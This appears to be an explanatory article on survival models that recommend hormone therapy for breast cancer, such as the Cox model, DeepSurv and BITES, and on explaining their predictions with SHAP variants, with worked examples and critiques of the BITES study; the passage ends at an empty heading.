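# Explaining individual treatment recommendations from survival models with SHAP values

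## Survival models, treatment recommendations and SHAP values

A survival model predicts the time until an event, such as death or the return of a cancer, from what doctors know about a patient at the start. Some survival models make one prediction for the patient with a treatment and another without it, and comparing the two gives a treatment recommendation. Many of these models are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and nobody can tell from their inner workings why they made a particular prediction. SHAP values (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) are widely used to explain such predictions. They split a single prediction into shares, one for each patient characteristic, or feature.

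In *BITES*, Schrod, Schäfer and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recommend whether to add hormone therapy to chemotherapy for breast cancer, and used SHAP values to see which features mattered. The features include menopausal status, tumour grade and hormone receptor status. Before menopause, the ovaries produce oestrogen and progesterone, which, as HealthyWomen explains, can promote the growth of certain breast cancers. Tumour grade is a pathologist's rating from 1 to 3. According to Susan G. Komen's *Tumor Grade*, it depends on how much the cancer cells look like normal cells and how many of them are dividing. Hormone receptors are proteins in the cancer cells that hormones bind to, and patients whose tumours have them may receive hormone therapy. The National Cancer Institute's *Hormone Therapy for Breast Cancer* explains that the therapy blocks the body's production of hormones or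 interferes with their effects on the cancer.

### Censoring, hazard and survival probability

In survival data, some patients' event times are unknown, for example because the study ended or the patient moved away before the event happened. These patients are right-censored, meaning we know only that they were event-free at the last contact. Each patient's record therefore has three parts, which *DeepSurv* (Katzman, Shaham and colleagues, 2016) lists as the features at the start, a length of time, and an indicator of whether that time ended in the event or at the last contact.

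Survival methods count a censored patient as at risk up to the last contact and use nothing after it. Discarding censored patients would bias the model, since those who reach the end of a study without an event are often long survivors, and counting their last contact as an event would make survival look too short. Using censored patients this way works only if censoring is unrelated to their prognosis once the model has taken the features into account. That condition often fails, and *SurvHTE-Bench* (Noroozizadeh, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) lists drop-out linked to prognosis among the common violations. If the sickest patients stop coming to appointments, those who remain look healthier than the whole group would have.

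Two quantities describe survival. The survival probability $S(t)$ is the chance of still being event-free after time $t$. The hazard $h(t)$ is the rate at which the event occurs at time $t$ among patients who have not yet had it:

$$h(t) = \lim_{\Delta \to 0} \frac{P(t \le T < t + \Delta \mid T \ge t)}{\Delta}$$

where $T$ is the time of the event. A hazard is a rate per unit of time, not a probability, and it can go up and down over the years. Adding it up over time gives the survival probability:

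$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$$

With a constant hazard of 0.1 per year, five-year survival is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. Doubling the hazard brings it to $e^{-1}$, about 37%.

### The Cox model

David Cox's proportional hazards model of 1972 is still the standard starting point. It splits the hazard into a part that depends only on time and a part that depends only on the patient:

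$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\, e^{s(x)}$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is the baseline hazard, which all patients share, and $s(x)$ is the log-hazard score of a patient with features $x$. In Cox's version, the score is a weighted sum of the features. Katzman and colleagues kept the rest of the model but computed the score with a neural network, an idea that goes back to David Faraggi and Richard Simon in 1995. In both versions, the ratio of two patients' hazards stays the same at all times. A patient whose score is 0.5 higher than another's has $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times the hazard in both the first month and the tenth year. With real treatments and tumours, this ratio can change over time.

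The fitting procedure has a consequence for everything that follows. At each moment when some patient has the event, one can look at the risk set, meaning everyone still under observation and event-free, and work out how probable it was that the event would fall on this patient and not on another. Under the Cox model, the probability for patient $i$ is

$$\frac{h_0(t)\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} h_0(t)\,e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

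with the sums running over the risk set. Every term contains the same $h_0(t)$, so it cancels. Multiplying these fractions over all the observed events gives the partial likelihood, and fitting the model means finding the weights that make it as large as possible. Censored patients contribute to the sums in the denominators until their last contact and never appear in a numerator.

Suppose three patients remain at risk, with scores of 0, 0 and 0.8. The chance that the next event falls on the third is $2.23 / (1 + 1 + 2.23)$, about 53%, against 33% if all three had equal scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves this fraction unchanged. The fit also stays the same if the dates change but the order of events does not. Schrod and colleagues describe Cox regression as learning an ordering of hazard rates rather than the exact time to the event. The difference between two scores corresponds to a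 ratio of hazards. A single score of 0.8 only places a patient relative to others under the same model, so it can't be used on its own to predict how long the patient will live.

To get from a score to a survival probability, an analyst has to estimate the baseline separately and put the two together. Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, give the formula:

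$$S(t \mid x) = S_0(t)^{\exp(s(x))}$$

where $S_0(t)$ is the survival probability of a patient with a score of zero. If that baseline patient has an 80% chance of being event-free at five years, a patient with a score of 0.8 has a chance of about 61%. If the baseline is 95%, the same score goes with 89%.

### Two ways to get a recommendation

The two simplest designs for recommending a treatment are known in machine learning as the S-learner and the T-learner. The S-learner (for "single") fits one model with the treatment as an input, while the T-learner (for "two") fits a separate model to each treatment arm. Both remain the usual baselines for newer methods. *Surv-IPTB* (2026), for example, compares a newer method with six others, each of which combines one of these designs with a Cox model, a random survival forest (an ensemble of decision trees) or a kernel estimator.

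In the one-model design, an analyst runs the same patient through the model twice, once with the treatment input set to "treated" and once with it set to "untreated". Katzman and colleagues subtract one log-hazard score from the other and recommend whichever treatment has the lower score. Both predictions share one baseline hazard, which cancels here too, so the difference is the logarithm of a hazard ratio.

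A plain Cox model is useless for this purpose. Write $w = 1$ for treated and $w = 0$ for untreated, and take a single feature $x$:

$$s = \beta x + \gamma w$$

The treated score minus the untreated score is $\gamma$, whatever the value of $x$. Every patient gets the same recommendation, namely the treatment that does better on average. Katzman and colleagues left the plain Cox model out of their comparison of recommendations for that reason, and Schrod and colleagues did the same. The cure is an interaction term, a product of feature and treatment:

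$$s = \beta x + \gamma w + \delta x w$$

Now the difference is $\gamma + \delta x$, which varies from patient to patient. Roblin, Cournède and Michiels (2025), in *Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects*, simulate trial data from a model of this kind, with a product term for every feature. In a Cox model, the analyst has to choose those terms in advance. A neural network or a forest can learn interactions that nobody specified, but it may also miss them, because treatment is only one input among many, its effect is often small next to that of the disease, and the usual safeguards against overfitting tend to shrink small effects.

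With one model per arm, the treatment cannot get lost in this way. One model is fitted only to treated patients and the other only to untreated ones, so every feature can have a different weight in each arm, and each arm has its own baseline hazard. However, each model has fewer patients to learn from. Two models fitted to separate groups will also differ somewhat by chance, and this difference can be mistaken for a treatment effect that varies between patients. With Cox-type models, the scores of the two arms are relative to different baselines, so subtracting one from the other does not give a hazard ratio. The comparison has to use a quantity that means the same thing in both arms, such as the survival probability at five years.

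Neither design is better in general. Noroozizadeh and colleagues ran 53 methods on 40 synthetic datasets with a known true effect for every patient, and no method was best throughout. Among the methods that work directly with survival models, the one-model design and a design that matches similar patients across arms performed well when censoring was heavy and when the data severely violated the usual assumptions. This somewhat favours the one-model design, but the evidence consists only of averages over synthetic datasets with five features each.

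### Treatment effects, prognostic features and predictive features

The quantity behind a recommendation is the treatment-effect estimate: the predicted outcome with treatment minus the predicted outcome without it, for patients with given characteristics. In symbols,

$$\tau(x) = E\left[\,y(T(1)) - y(T(0)) \mid X = x\,\right]$$

where $T(1)$ and $T(0)$ are the times at which the event would happen with and without treatment, and $y$ turns a time into the outcome of interest. For Roblin and colleagues the benefit in a trial is the difference in survival at a time fixed beforehand; a patient with a predicted five-year survival of 70% on treatment and 62% off it has an estimated benefit of eight percentage points. Noroozizadeh and colleagues mainly use the average event-free time up to a chosen horizon.

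Papers call this quantity the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) or the individual treatment effect (ITE). The second name is too strong, because no dataset records the same patient's outcome under both treatments. The model instead estimates an average effect over patients with similar recorded features. That estimate is trustworthy only if no unrecorded factor affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and if every kind of patient had a real chance of receiving each treatment (overlap).

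A feature in such a model can be prognostic, meaning it predicts the outcome whatever the treatment, or predictive, meaning it predicts how much difference the treatment makes, or both. In the Cox model with an interaction term, $\beta$ captures the prognostic part and $\delta$ the predictive part. The terms are easy to confuse, because a feature can predict survival extremely well without being "predictive" in this sense, in which case it doesn't help in choosing a treatment. For example, if having many cancerous lymph nodes tripled the hazard in both arms, it would strongly affect survival predictions but leave the hazard ratio between the treatments unchanged.

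Roblin and colleagues also distinguish quantitative from qualitative interactions. In a quantitative interaction, a feature changes the size of the treatment effect but not its direction, while in a qualitative interaction, the treatment can go from helping to harming as the feature changes. Only a qualitative interaction can reverse a recommendation based on survival alone, but a quantitative one matters once side effects or costs are considered. Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, prove that a Cox model with no interactions in its score still has them in its hazards and survival probabilities.

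### How SHAP values divide a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The values are based on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the participants according to what each one adds. In a SHAP analysis, the features are the participants, and the proceeds are the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction.

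To find out what a feature adds, one has to know what the prediction would be without it, and a fitted model will not run with an input missing. One older approach was to retrain the model on every possible subset of the features. SHAP software usually does something cheaper: it keeps the known features at the patient's own values, fills in the left-out ones with values from a reference population, and averages the resulting predictions. "Leaving out menopausal status" thus means averaging over the menopausal statuses of other patients. It does not mean predicting for somebody who has none. (Lundberg and Lee's formal definition averages only over patients who share the known values, which comes to the same thing when the features are independent. The choice of reference population is a large subject of its own.)

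Write $v(S)$ for the average prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The SHAP value of feature $i$, out of $p$ features, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(p - |S| - 1)!}{p!}\,\left[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\right]$$

where $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket is the change in the average prediction when feature $i$ becomes known in addition to those in $S$. The fraction in front is easier than it looks. If the features become known one at a time, in random order, it is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. A SHAP value is therefore the average change that a feature brings about, over all the orders in which the features could arrive.

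The changes along any one order add up to the whole distance from the average prediction to the patient's own, and so do their averages. This gives the additivity rule:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_p$$

The prediction $f(x)$ equals the base value $\phi_0$, which is the average prediction over the reference population, plus the sum of the attributions. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy and prove that the Shapley formula is the only additive rule that satisfies it along with two others. The other two are that a missing feature gets no credit, and that a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Their proof determines how to divide the credit once $v$ is fixed, but the analyst still has to choose which prediction to explain and which patients to average over.

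### An example by hand

In a simple example, a model has one part per treatment arm and only two features. The log-hazard score for the untreated arm starts at zero, with 0.6 added if the patient is post-menopausal and 0.2 added if the tumour is grade 3. Half of the reference population is post-menopausal, half has a grade 3 tumour, and the two features are independent. The grade 3 share is plausible, since *Breast Cancer Grading*, a poster for pathologists, gives the same figure for British cancers found through symptoms.

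The patient is post-menopausal and has a grade 3 tumour. A feature that is still unknown contributes its average, which is 0.3 for menopausal status and 0.1 for grade.

| Known features | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Menopausal status | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Grade | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Both | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 |

The base value is 0.4. Learning menopausal status first raises the score from 0.4 to 0.7, and learning it after grade raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8. The change is 0.3 in both orders, so the SHAP value of menopausal status is +0.3. Grade adds 0.1 in both orders, so its SHAP value is +0.1. The base value and the two SHAP values add up to the patient's score, 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8.

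Menopausal status gets a SHAP value of 0.3, rather than its weight of 0.6 in the model, because the patient is compared with an average patient, whose value for this feature is 0.5. For any weighted sum of independent features, the SHAP value is the weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value, here 0.6 × (1 − 0.5). Lundberg and Lee call this shortcut Linear SHAP. Their paper gives the model's constant term as the base value in this case, which is right only when every feature has an average of zero. In the example, the constant term is 0 but the base value is 0.4.

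The order in which features are added matters once they interact. Suppose the untreated score had an extra 0.4 for patients who are both post-menopausal and grade 3, a quarter of the reference population. The four averages become 0.5, 0.9, 0.7 and 1.2. Menopausal status now adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, +0.45. Grade adds 0.2 or 0.3, so its attribution is +0.25. The attributions still add up to the difference between 0.5 and 1.2, but they don't show the interaction separately. A model with no interaction, with weights of 0.9 and 0.5 and a constant term of −0.2, would give this patient the same base value and the same two attributions.

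## The hormone treatment study used as the main example

Schrod and colleagues published their study in *Bioinformatics* in June 2022, after a preprint with the same results table. They built BITES (Balanced Individual Treatment Effect for Survival data) to learn from records in which doctors chose patients' treatments rather than assigning them at random. They trained it on breast cancer patients from Rotterdam, tested its recommendations on patients from a German trial, and then drew SHAP plots of its predictions for the German patients.

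### How BITES makes a recommendation

BITES is a compromise between the one-model and two-model designs. Several neural network layers, shared by both treatments, first turn a patient's features into a new list of numbers called the latent representation. The network then splits into two branches, one for patients with hormone therapy and one for patients without. Each branch produces a log-hazard score and has its own baseline hazard. The smaller group benefits from what the shared layers learn from the larger one, and because the treatment determines which branch is used, it can't be overlooked among the other inputs.

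Training minimises a sum of three terms:

$$L = q\,L_0 + (1 - q)\,L_1 + \alpha D$$

$L_0$ and $L_1$ are the Cox losses (the negative logarithm of the partial likelihood) for untreated and treated patients, and $q$ is the untreated share of the training data, about 0.78 here. $D$ is a balancing penalty. Each patient is a point in the latent representation, so the two arms form two clouds of points, and $D$ is roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud into the other. Without the penalty, each branch learns from patients who tended to get its treatment but has to make predictions for a different kind of patient. The penalty pushes the shared layers towards a representation in which the arms look alike.

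The setting $\alpha$ controls how strongly BITES balances the treatment arms. Schrod and colleagues call the version without balancing ($\alpha = 0$) ITES. Stronger balancing can remove useful information, because a feature that separates the arms may also predict the outcome. Balancing also doesn't correct for factors that nobody recorded. In a simulation where treatment depended on the features, BITES chose the better treatment more often than the other methods when it had at least 1,200 training patients. With 600, no method did better than treating everybody.

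For the recommendation, BITES combines each score with its arm's baseline and finds the time at which the predicted survival probability falls to 50%, the predicted median. The treatment-effect estimate is the difference between the two medians:

$$\tau(x) = S_1^{-1}(0.5 \mid x) - S_0^{-1}(0.5 \mid x)$$

The model recommends hormone therapy if the predicted median survival time is longer with it than without it. With a constant hazard of 0.12 per year without treatment and 0.10 with it, the medians would be 5.8 and 6.9 years, so the model would recommend treatment. The rule is hard to apply to patients with a good prognosis, because their predicted survival curves may still be above 50% when follow-up ends, and their medians can then only be obtained by extrapolation.

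### The Rotterdam and German patients

Royston and Altman (2013) paired the two datasets before anyone used them for treatment recommendations. In *External validation of a Cox prognostic model*, they fitted a model to one and tested it on the other to show how such testing should be done. They started with 2,982 records in the Rotterdam tumour bank and kept the 1,546 patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. The German Breast Cancer Study Group (GBSG) had recruited 720 such patients between 1984 and 1989, and 686 of them had complete records. Katzman and colleagues reused both datasets for DeepSurv. Schrod and colleagues took the Rotterdam data from Katzman and colleagues, but report 1,545 patients.

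| | Rotterdam (training) | German trial (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,546 | 686 |
| Received hormone therapy | 339 (22%) | 246 (36%) |
| Post-menopausal | 918 (59%) | 396 (58%) |
| Mean age | 56.0 | 53.1 |
| Mean number of cancerous lymph nodes | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Recurrence or death within seven years | 965 (62%) | 299 (44%) |

The Rotterdam doctors did not assign hormone therapy at random. *adjustedCurves* (2024) illustrates that, in the full tumour bank, treated patients have much lower survival than untreated ones until one adjusts for the differences between the two groups.

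Schrod and colleagues describe the 339 treated patients as having had chemotherapy plus hormone therapy, and all the others as having had chemotherapy alone. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Transfer Learning for Survival Prediction and Treatment Inference*, found that only 552 of the 1,207 Rotterdam patients with affected lymph nodes and no hormone therapy had chemotherapy on record. The untreated arm used to train BITES therefore mixed patients with and without chemotherapy, whereas every patient in the German test set had it. As a result, BITES did not learn the effect of adding hormone therapy to chemotherapy.

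Royston and Altman left out tumour grade because the two groups had measured it by different protocols. According to RDocumentation, the Rotterdam data contain only grades 2 and 3, so a model trained on them has no grade 1 patients to learn from. Sauerbrei, Royston and colleagues (1999), in *Modelling the effects of standard prognostic factors in node-positive breast cancer*, count 81 German patients with grade 1. Apart from treatment, BITES uses the same six features that Royston and Altman considered, except that it has grade instead of tumour size. Schrod and colleagues don't explain this change in their main text, so anyone rerunning the analysis should first check what the grade column holds.

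### How many of the German patients were randomised?

Katzman and colleagues call the German study a randomised clinical trial. Schrod and colleagues also call it a controlled randomised trial, but add that only about 65% of the hormone treatment assignments were random. The reason lies in the design, which the trial group called a comprehensive cohort study. Doctors asked every eligible patient to accept randomisation. Patients who declined stayed in the study, and they or their physicians chose the treatment. (Acceptance varied a great deal. Schmoor and colleagues (1996), in *Randomized and non-randomized patients in clinical trials*, put it at 35% across three trials by the same group.)

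*Randomized 2 x 2 trial evaluating hormonal treatment* (Schumacher et al., 1994) reports that 473 of the 720 recruits (66%) were randomised, 184 to receive the hormone drug tamoxifen and 289 not to. The public data leave out 34 recruits with incomplete records, so between 439 and 473 of the remaining 686 patients (64% to 69%) accepted randomisation. The 65% figure is therefore about right as the share of patients who were randomised.

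The number of randomised patients is higher than the number whose hormone treatment was decided at random. The trial randomised patients to tamoxifen or no tamoxifen, and to three or six cycles of chemotherapy. Sauerbrei and colleagues explain that the group changed the protocol in December 1986, and from then on premenopausal patients were randomised only for the number of chemotherapy cycles. This would account for the surplus of 105 patients without tamoxifen. If the randomisation was otherwise even, only about 370 of the 720 recruits had their hormone treatment decided at random.

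The change matters here because it involves menopausal status, one of the two features that seemed to alter the treatment effect. Sauerbrei and colleagues write that age and menopausal status strongly influenced who received hormone therapy. *Selective randomization inference for subgroup effects with continuous biomarkers* (2025) reports that, in a subset of 439 patients, 69% of the treated and 48% of the untreated were post-menopausal.

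An analyst can't solve the problem by dropping the non-randomised patients, because the public file doesn't identify them. Its documentation in the R survival package, *Breast cancer data sets used in Royston and Altman (2013)*, lists eleven variables, none of which records who accepted randomisation. Researchers disagree on how to treat the data. *Causal machine learning for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2024) treats all 686 patients as randomised and swaps the sizes of the two arms. *Direct Learning of Treatment-Benefit Rankings for Restricted Mean Survival Time* (2026) also takes hormone therapy as the randomised treatment. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) examines how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to undo the apparent benefit of tamoxifen. Given the trial's history, allowing for confounding in this way is the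 sound approach.

### Recurrence or death?

The recorded event is recurrence or death, whichever came first. Sauerbrei and colleagues count 299 such events among the 686 patients but only 171 deaths, so at least 128 of the patients with an event were alive after a recurrence. Therneau confirms in *Recreating a Royston and Altman paper* that the public German file has no separate time of death, so nobody can use it to find out whether a recommendation would lengthen life. The "median survival" that BITES compares is the median time to recurrence or death.

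The published version of the BITES paper correctly defines the outcome as recurrence-free survival, though its conclusion still refers to effects on "patient survival". In the preprint, Schrod and colleagues had written of an increased risk of death and labelled the curves simply as survival probability. Katzman and colleagues made a larger error, stating that nearly 90% of the Rotterdam patients had an observed death time. The figure seems to come from a remark by Royston and Altman that 965 of the 1,080 events, nearly 90%, fell within the first 84 months. Only 62% of the patients had an event in that period, and many of those events were recurrences.

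Even this endpoint is uncertain for some patients. Therneau notes that 43 patients in the full Rotterdam data died with no recorded recurrence, but after doctors had stopped checking for one. Counting them as event-free until death reproduces Royston and Altman's 965 events, but assumes that any recurrence after the checks stopped would have been recorded.

### Results on the German patients

Schrod and colleagues compared BITES with six other methods. They used the Cox model, T-DeepSurv and the random survival forest as T-learners, and DeepSurv as an S-learner. SurvITE is an earlier neural network that predicts the hazard in separate time intervals for each treatment.

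| Method | Share recommended hormone therapy | p-value | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox model | 100% | 0.0034 | 0.471 |
| DeepSurv | 100% | 0.0034 | 0.671 |
| SurvITE | 98.1% | 0.0039 | 0.631 |
| T-DeepSurv | 92.9% | 0.2023 | 0.652 |
| BITES | 83.4% | 0.000016 | 0.666 |
| Random survival forest | 82.5% | 0.0013 | 0.675 |
| ITES | 75.8% | 0.000198 | 0.676 |

The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model predicts a worse outcome for the patient who had the event first. Random guessing scores 0.5. BITES ranks in the middle of a group of models with similar scores. The Cox model does worse than guessing, although an ordinary Cox model scored 0.658 when Katzman and colleagues tested it on the same pair of datasets. This baseline was probably fitted or scored incorrectly, so beating it is little evidence that a model predicts well.

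A model with a good C-index can still make poor recommendations, because the C-index only measures predictions under the treatment each patient actually received. In one of Schrod and colleagues' simulations, DeepSurv ranked patients well, but its treatment choices were no better than treating everyone.

### The "recommended versus anti-recommended" comparison

The p-values come from a test that Katzman and colleagues had used for DeepSurv. They split the patients by whether the treatment they had received matched the model's recommendation, then used a log-rank test to check whether events came faster in one group than in the other. For DeepSurv, the median event-free time was 40.1 months in the "recommended" group and 31.8 months in the "anti-recommended" group. Katzman and colleagues concluded that following the network's advice would significantly lengthen patients' lives, but the test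 cannot establish this because its endpoint includes recurrence.

When a model recommends hormone therapy for everyone, the recommended group is just the 246 treated patients and the anti-recommended group is the 440 untreated ones. That is why the Cox model and DeepSurv have the same p-value in the table. The 0.0034 is the ordinary comparison of the two arms, and a rule that ignores the patient altogether would get it too. (Among the randomised patients alone, the 1994 report had found a relative risk of 0.75 with tamoxifen, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.04.)

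BITES recommends treatment for 83.4% of the patients, or about 572. Its two groups therefore differ from the treated and untreated arms only in the placement of the other 114 patients. Moving a small number of patients between groups can change the p-value a lot. T-DeepSurv departs from the treat-everyone rule for only about 49 patients, and its p-value is 0.20 instead of 0.0034.

The comparison can also favour a model that has no information about treatment effects. Suppose that 480 of 600 patients are at high risk, with a 50% chance of an event, and 120 are at low risk, with a 20% chance. A third of the patients, chosen at random, receive a treatment that has no effect. A model recommends treatment for the high-risk patients only. The recommended group consists of 160 treated high-risk patients and 80 untreated low-risk patients, and 40% of them have an event. The anti-recommended group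 consists of 320 untreated high-risk patients and 40 treated low-risk patients, and 47% of them have an event. The model appears to help because more of the low-risk patients are in the recommended group.

This distortion disappears if half of each risk group gets the treatment, and it reverses if the model recommends no treatment for high-risk patients instead. In the German data, only 36% of patients had hormone therapy, and the share depended on menopausal status. Schrod and colleagues don't describe the 114 patients in their main text, so readers can't tell which way the bias went.

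Schrod and colleagues mention only in passing the comparison that comes closest to testing whether BITES does better than treating everyone. Their recommended group did somewhat better than the treated arm, and their anti-recommended group did somewhat worse than the untreated arm, but neither difference was significant. The log-rank test is not well suited to this comparison, because it assumes separate groups and most of the patients here are in both of the groups being compared. Still, the abstract's claim of successful validation in an independent cohort is too strong. The small p-value mainly reflects that treated patients did better on average, and there is no clear evidence that tailoring the treatment added any benefit.

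### The SHAP plots

Schrod and colleagues then made two beeswarm plots for the German patients, one for the branch without hormone therapy and one for the branch with it. Each dot shows one patient's SHAP value for one feature, colored red for high feature values and blue for low ones. Positive SHAP values mean a higher predicted hazard.

The number of cancerous lymph nodes had the widest range in both plots, from about −0.5 to about 1, and more nodes were associated with a higher hazard. This is consistent with earlier work on the same German patients, in which Sauerbrei and colleagues estimated that having ten or more affected nodes multiplies the hazard by about 3.7 compared with having one to three.

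The SHAP values for menopausal status and grade differed between the two plots. Being post-menopausal raised the predicted hazard much more in the untreated branch than in the treated one. Grade 3 tumours had SHAP values of up to 0.5 in the treated branch and much smaller ones in the untreated branch. Schrod and colleagues saw "strong hints" that hormone treatment reduces the negative effect of menopause and increases that of high grade. It is doubtful that two separate plots can show this, because each one only compares patients within its own branch.

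The published version adds clinical support that the preprint lacked, which suggests that the authors found it after seeing the plots. For menopausal status, they cite a comparison of ten and five years of hormone therapy, which addresses how long to treat rather than whether to treat. For grade, they cite a more relevant study, a reanalysis of a Stockholm trial in which tamoxifen had a significant benefit only for patients with lower-grade tumours. However, that analysis covered only tumours with oestrogen receptors, and 38% of the German patients were below the trial's cut-off for having them. The authors also caution that some premenopausal patients may benefit from hormone treatment.

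Computing a SHAP value uses only a patient's features and the fitted model, not the patient's outcome, so the plots deserve no extra weight for showing patients from a trial. If the model learned a false pattern from the Rotterdam records, the plots for the German patients would show it just as clearly. The plots also don't explain the recommendation itself, because each one breaks down the hazard prediction of a single branch, while the recommendation depends on the difference between two predicted medians.

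## Choosing which model output to explain

SHAP software divides whatever number the analyst gives it among the model's input features. BITES and similar models produce several numbers for one patient: a log-hazard score in each treatment arm, a survival probability at any chosen time, a median survival time, and the difference between the arms on any of these measures. SHAP values for different outputs have different meanings and often different units, and a feature that ranks first for one output can have a SHAP value of zero for another.

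*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) classifies SHAP analyses by the quantity they explain, which can be a model of who gets treated, a model of the outcome under a given treatment, or the treatment-effect estimate. The paper's own method explains a fourth quantity, the bias that comes from leaving features out of the adjustment. Explaining an outcome model mainly identifies prognostic features, while explaining the treatment-effect estimate identifies predictive ones. If a feature lowers the predicted outcome by the same amount with and without treatment, SHAP attributes part of the prediction to it in both outcome models, but its effect cancels out of the difference between them.

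The two beeswarm plots by Schrod and colleagues each explain the outcome model for one treatment arm. Prognostic features should therefore dominate both plots, and the number of cancerous lymph nodes did have the widest range in each.

### The log-hazard score in one arm

In the example worked by hand earlier, the patient had SHAP values of +0.3 for menopausal status and +0.1 for grade. These are differences in log hazard, so exponentiating them gives hazard multipliers of 1.35 for menopausal status and 1.11 for grade. Together they make this patient's hazard 1.49 times that of a patient whose score equals the base value.

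The log-hazard score is the simplest output to explain because a Cox-type model adds up its terms on the log-hazard scale. A feature with a fixed weight gets the same SHAP value at every time point. However, the score leaves out the baseline hazard, so the attributions can explain why a patient's hazard is higher than that of others on the same treatment, but not how high it is.

### Survival probability at a set time

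To explain a survival probability, the analyst must first combine the score with the baseline. Suppose a patient with a score of zero has an 80% chance of being event-free at five years. The average predictions in the same example are then as follows.

| Known features | Average five-year survival |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Menopausal status | 63.7% |
| Grade | 68.5% |
| Both | 60.9% |

The SHAP values are −7.4 percentage points for menopausal status and −2.6 for grade. They are negative because a higher hazard means lower survival.

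Menopausal status lowers predicted survival by 7.2 percentage points if it becomes known first and by 7.6 points if it becomes known after grade, even though the score contains no interaction. Langbein and colleagues proved this effect for Cox models in 2026. Each feature multiplies the hazard by a fixed amount, but the resulting change in survival probability depends on the patient's other features. SHAP values on the survival scale therefore include a share of interactions that come only from converting the score to a survival probability.

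### SurvSHAP(t): a SHAP value at each time point

A five-year figure ignores the rest of the survival curve. Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), in *SurvSHAP(t)*, extended SHAP to the whole curve. The method works with any model that predicts one, and it has four steps:

1. List the distinct times at which events happened in the training data.
2. For each set of known features, fill in the unknown ones from the reference population and average the predicted survival curves.
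3. At each listed time, calculate the SHAP values from these averages in the usual way. (The software can process all the times at once, and it can sample the orderings when there are too many features to go through them all.)
4. Join up the values for each feature, which gives one curve per feature.

At every time point, the average survival probability plus the feature curves equals the patient's own predicted survival probability. For the patient in the example, with a baseline that falls from 95% at one year to 50% at fifteen, the method would give these values (rounded):

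| Time | Baseline survival | Average prediction | Menopausal status | Grade | Patient's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 92.3% | −2.3 points | −0.8 points | 89.2% |
| 5 years | 80% | 70.9% | −7.4 points | −2.6 points | 60.9% |
| 15 years | 50% | 35.6% | −10.8 points | −3.5 points | 21.4% |

Krzyziński and colleagues present the method as a way to detect features whose effect changes over time, but a changing SHAP value alone does not show that the effect changes. Both features in the table have a constant effect on the log-hazard score, yet their SHAP values grow more than fourfold between the first year and the fifteenth. They would shrink again once nearly everyone had had the event. A curve that changes sign is better evidence of a changing effect, and Krzyziński and colleagues propose a measure of how often this happens. In a Cox model without interactions, the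 curve for a feature with only two values never changes sign.

To rank features, they take the absolute value of each curve and add it up over time:

$$\psi_j = \int_0^{t_m} |\phi_j(t)|\,dt$$

where $\phi_j(t)$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ at time $t$ and $t_m$ is the last event time. Taking absolute values removes the direction, so a high rank can belong to a feature that improves survival or to one that worsens it. Without the absolute value, the area under a feature's curve has a useful meaning of its own. The area under a survival curve up to five years is the average event-free time within those five years (the restricted survival time), and SHAP values add up in the same way as the outputs they explain. The signed area is therefore the feature's SHAP value for restricted survival time, in months.

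### Median survival and median-SHAP

SHAP values for a predicted median survival time are easy to read because they are in months or years. However, survival times are often skewed, and the few patients who live far longer than the rest pull up the base value, which is the average prediction for the reference population. Suppose this population consists of five patients with predicted medians of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 25 years, which average 8 years. A patient with a predicted median of 6 years is 2 years below the base value, so the SHAP values add up to −2, although only one of the five reference patients has a longer predicted survival.

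In *Explainable AI for survival analysis*, Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2022) therefore replaced the average with the median. Their median-SHAP fills in the unknown features as before, but $v(S)$ is now the median of the resulting predictions. In the example, the base value becomes 4 years and the attributions add up to +2. Median-SHAP also compares the patient with a real person, the one with the median prediction, whereas no patient in the example has a prediction of 8 years.

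The patient with the median predicted survival may not be typical in other respects. In a heart attack dataset of 500 patients, this patient was 59 years old, had a heart rate of 117 and had already experienced heart failure. Another patient with almost the same predicted survival could have had quite different features.

Ter-Minassian and colleagues tested the method on this dataset and on 198 breast cancer patients. They trained a second model to predict whether a patient's predicted survival was above the median, and compared its attributions with those for survival time. In each dataset, Median-SHAP matched the second model's attributions more closely than ordinary SHAP did for three of the four features they report. This is weak support, since a test based on the median favours a method built on the median.

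In their 2025 review, Langbein and colleagues object that median-SHAP only suits models that predict a survival time, which are rare in practice. With Ter-Minassian and colleagues' formula, the values add up to the prediction, contrary to what the review says, because the changes along any ordering still sum to the difference between $v$ with all features known and $v$ with none known. Unlike ordinary SHAP values, a patient's median-SHAP values in one arm can't be subtracted from those in the other to explain the difference between the arms, because a median of differences is generally not the difference of the medians.

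### Why the BITES plots do not explain its recommendations

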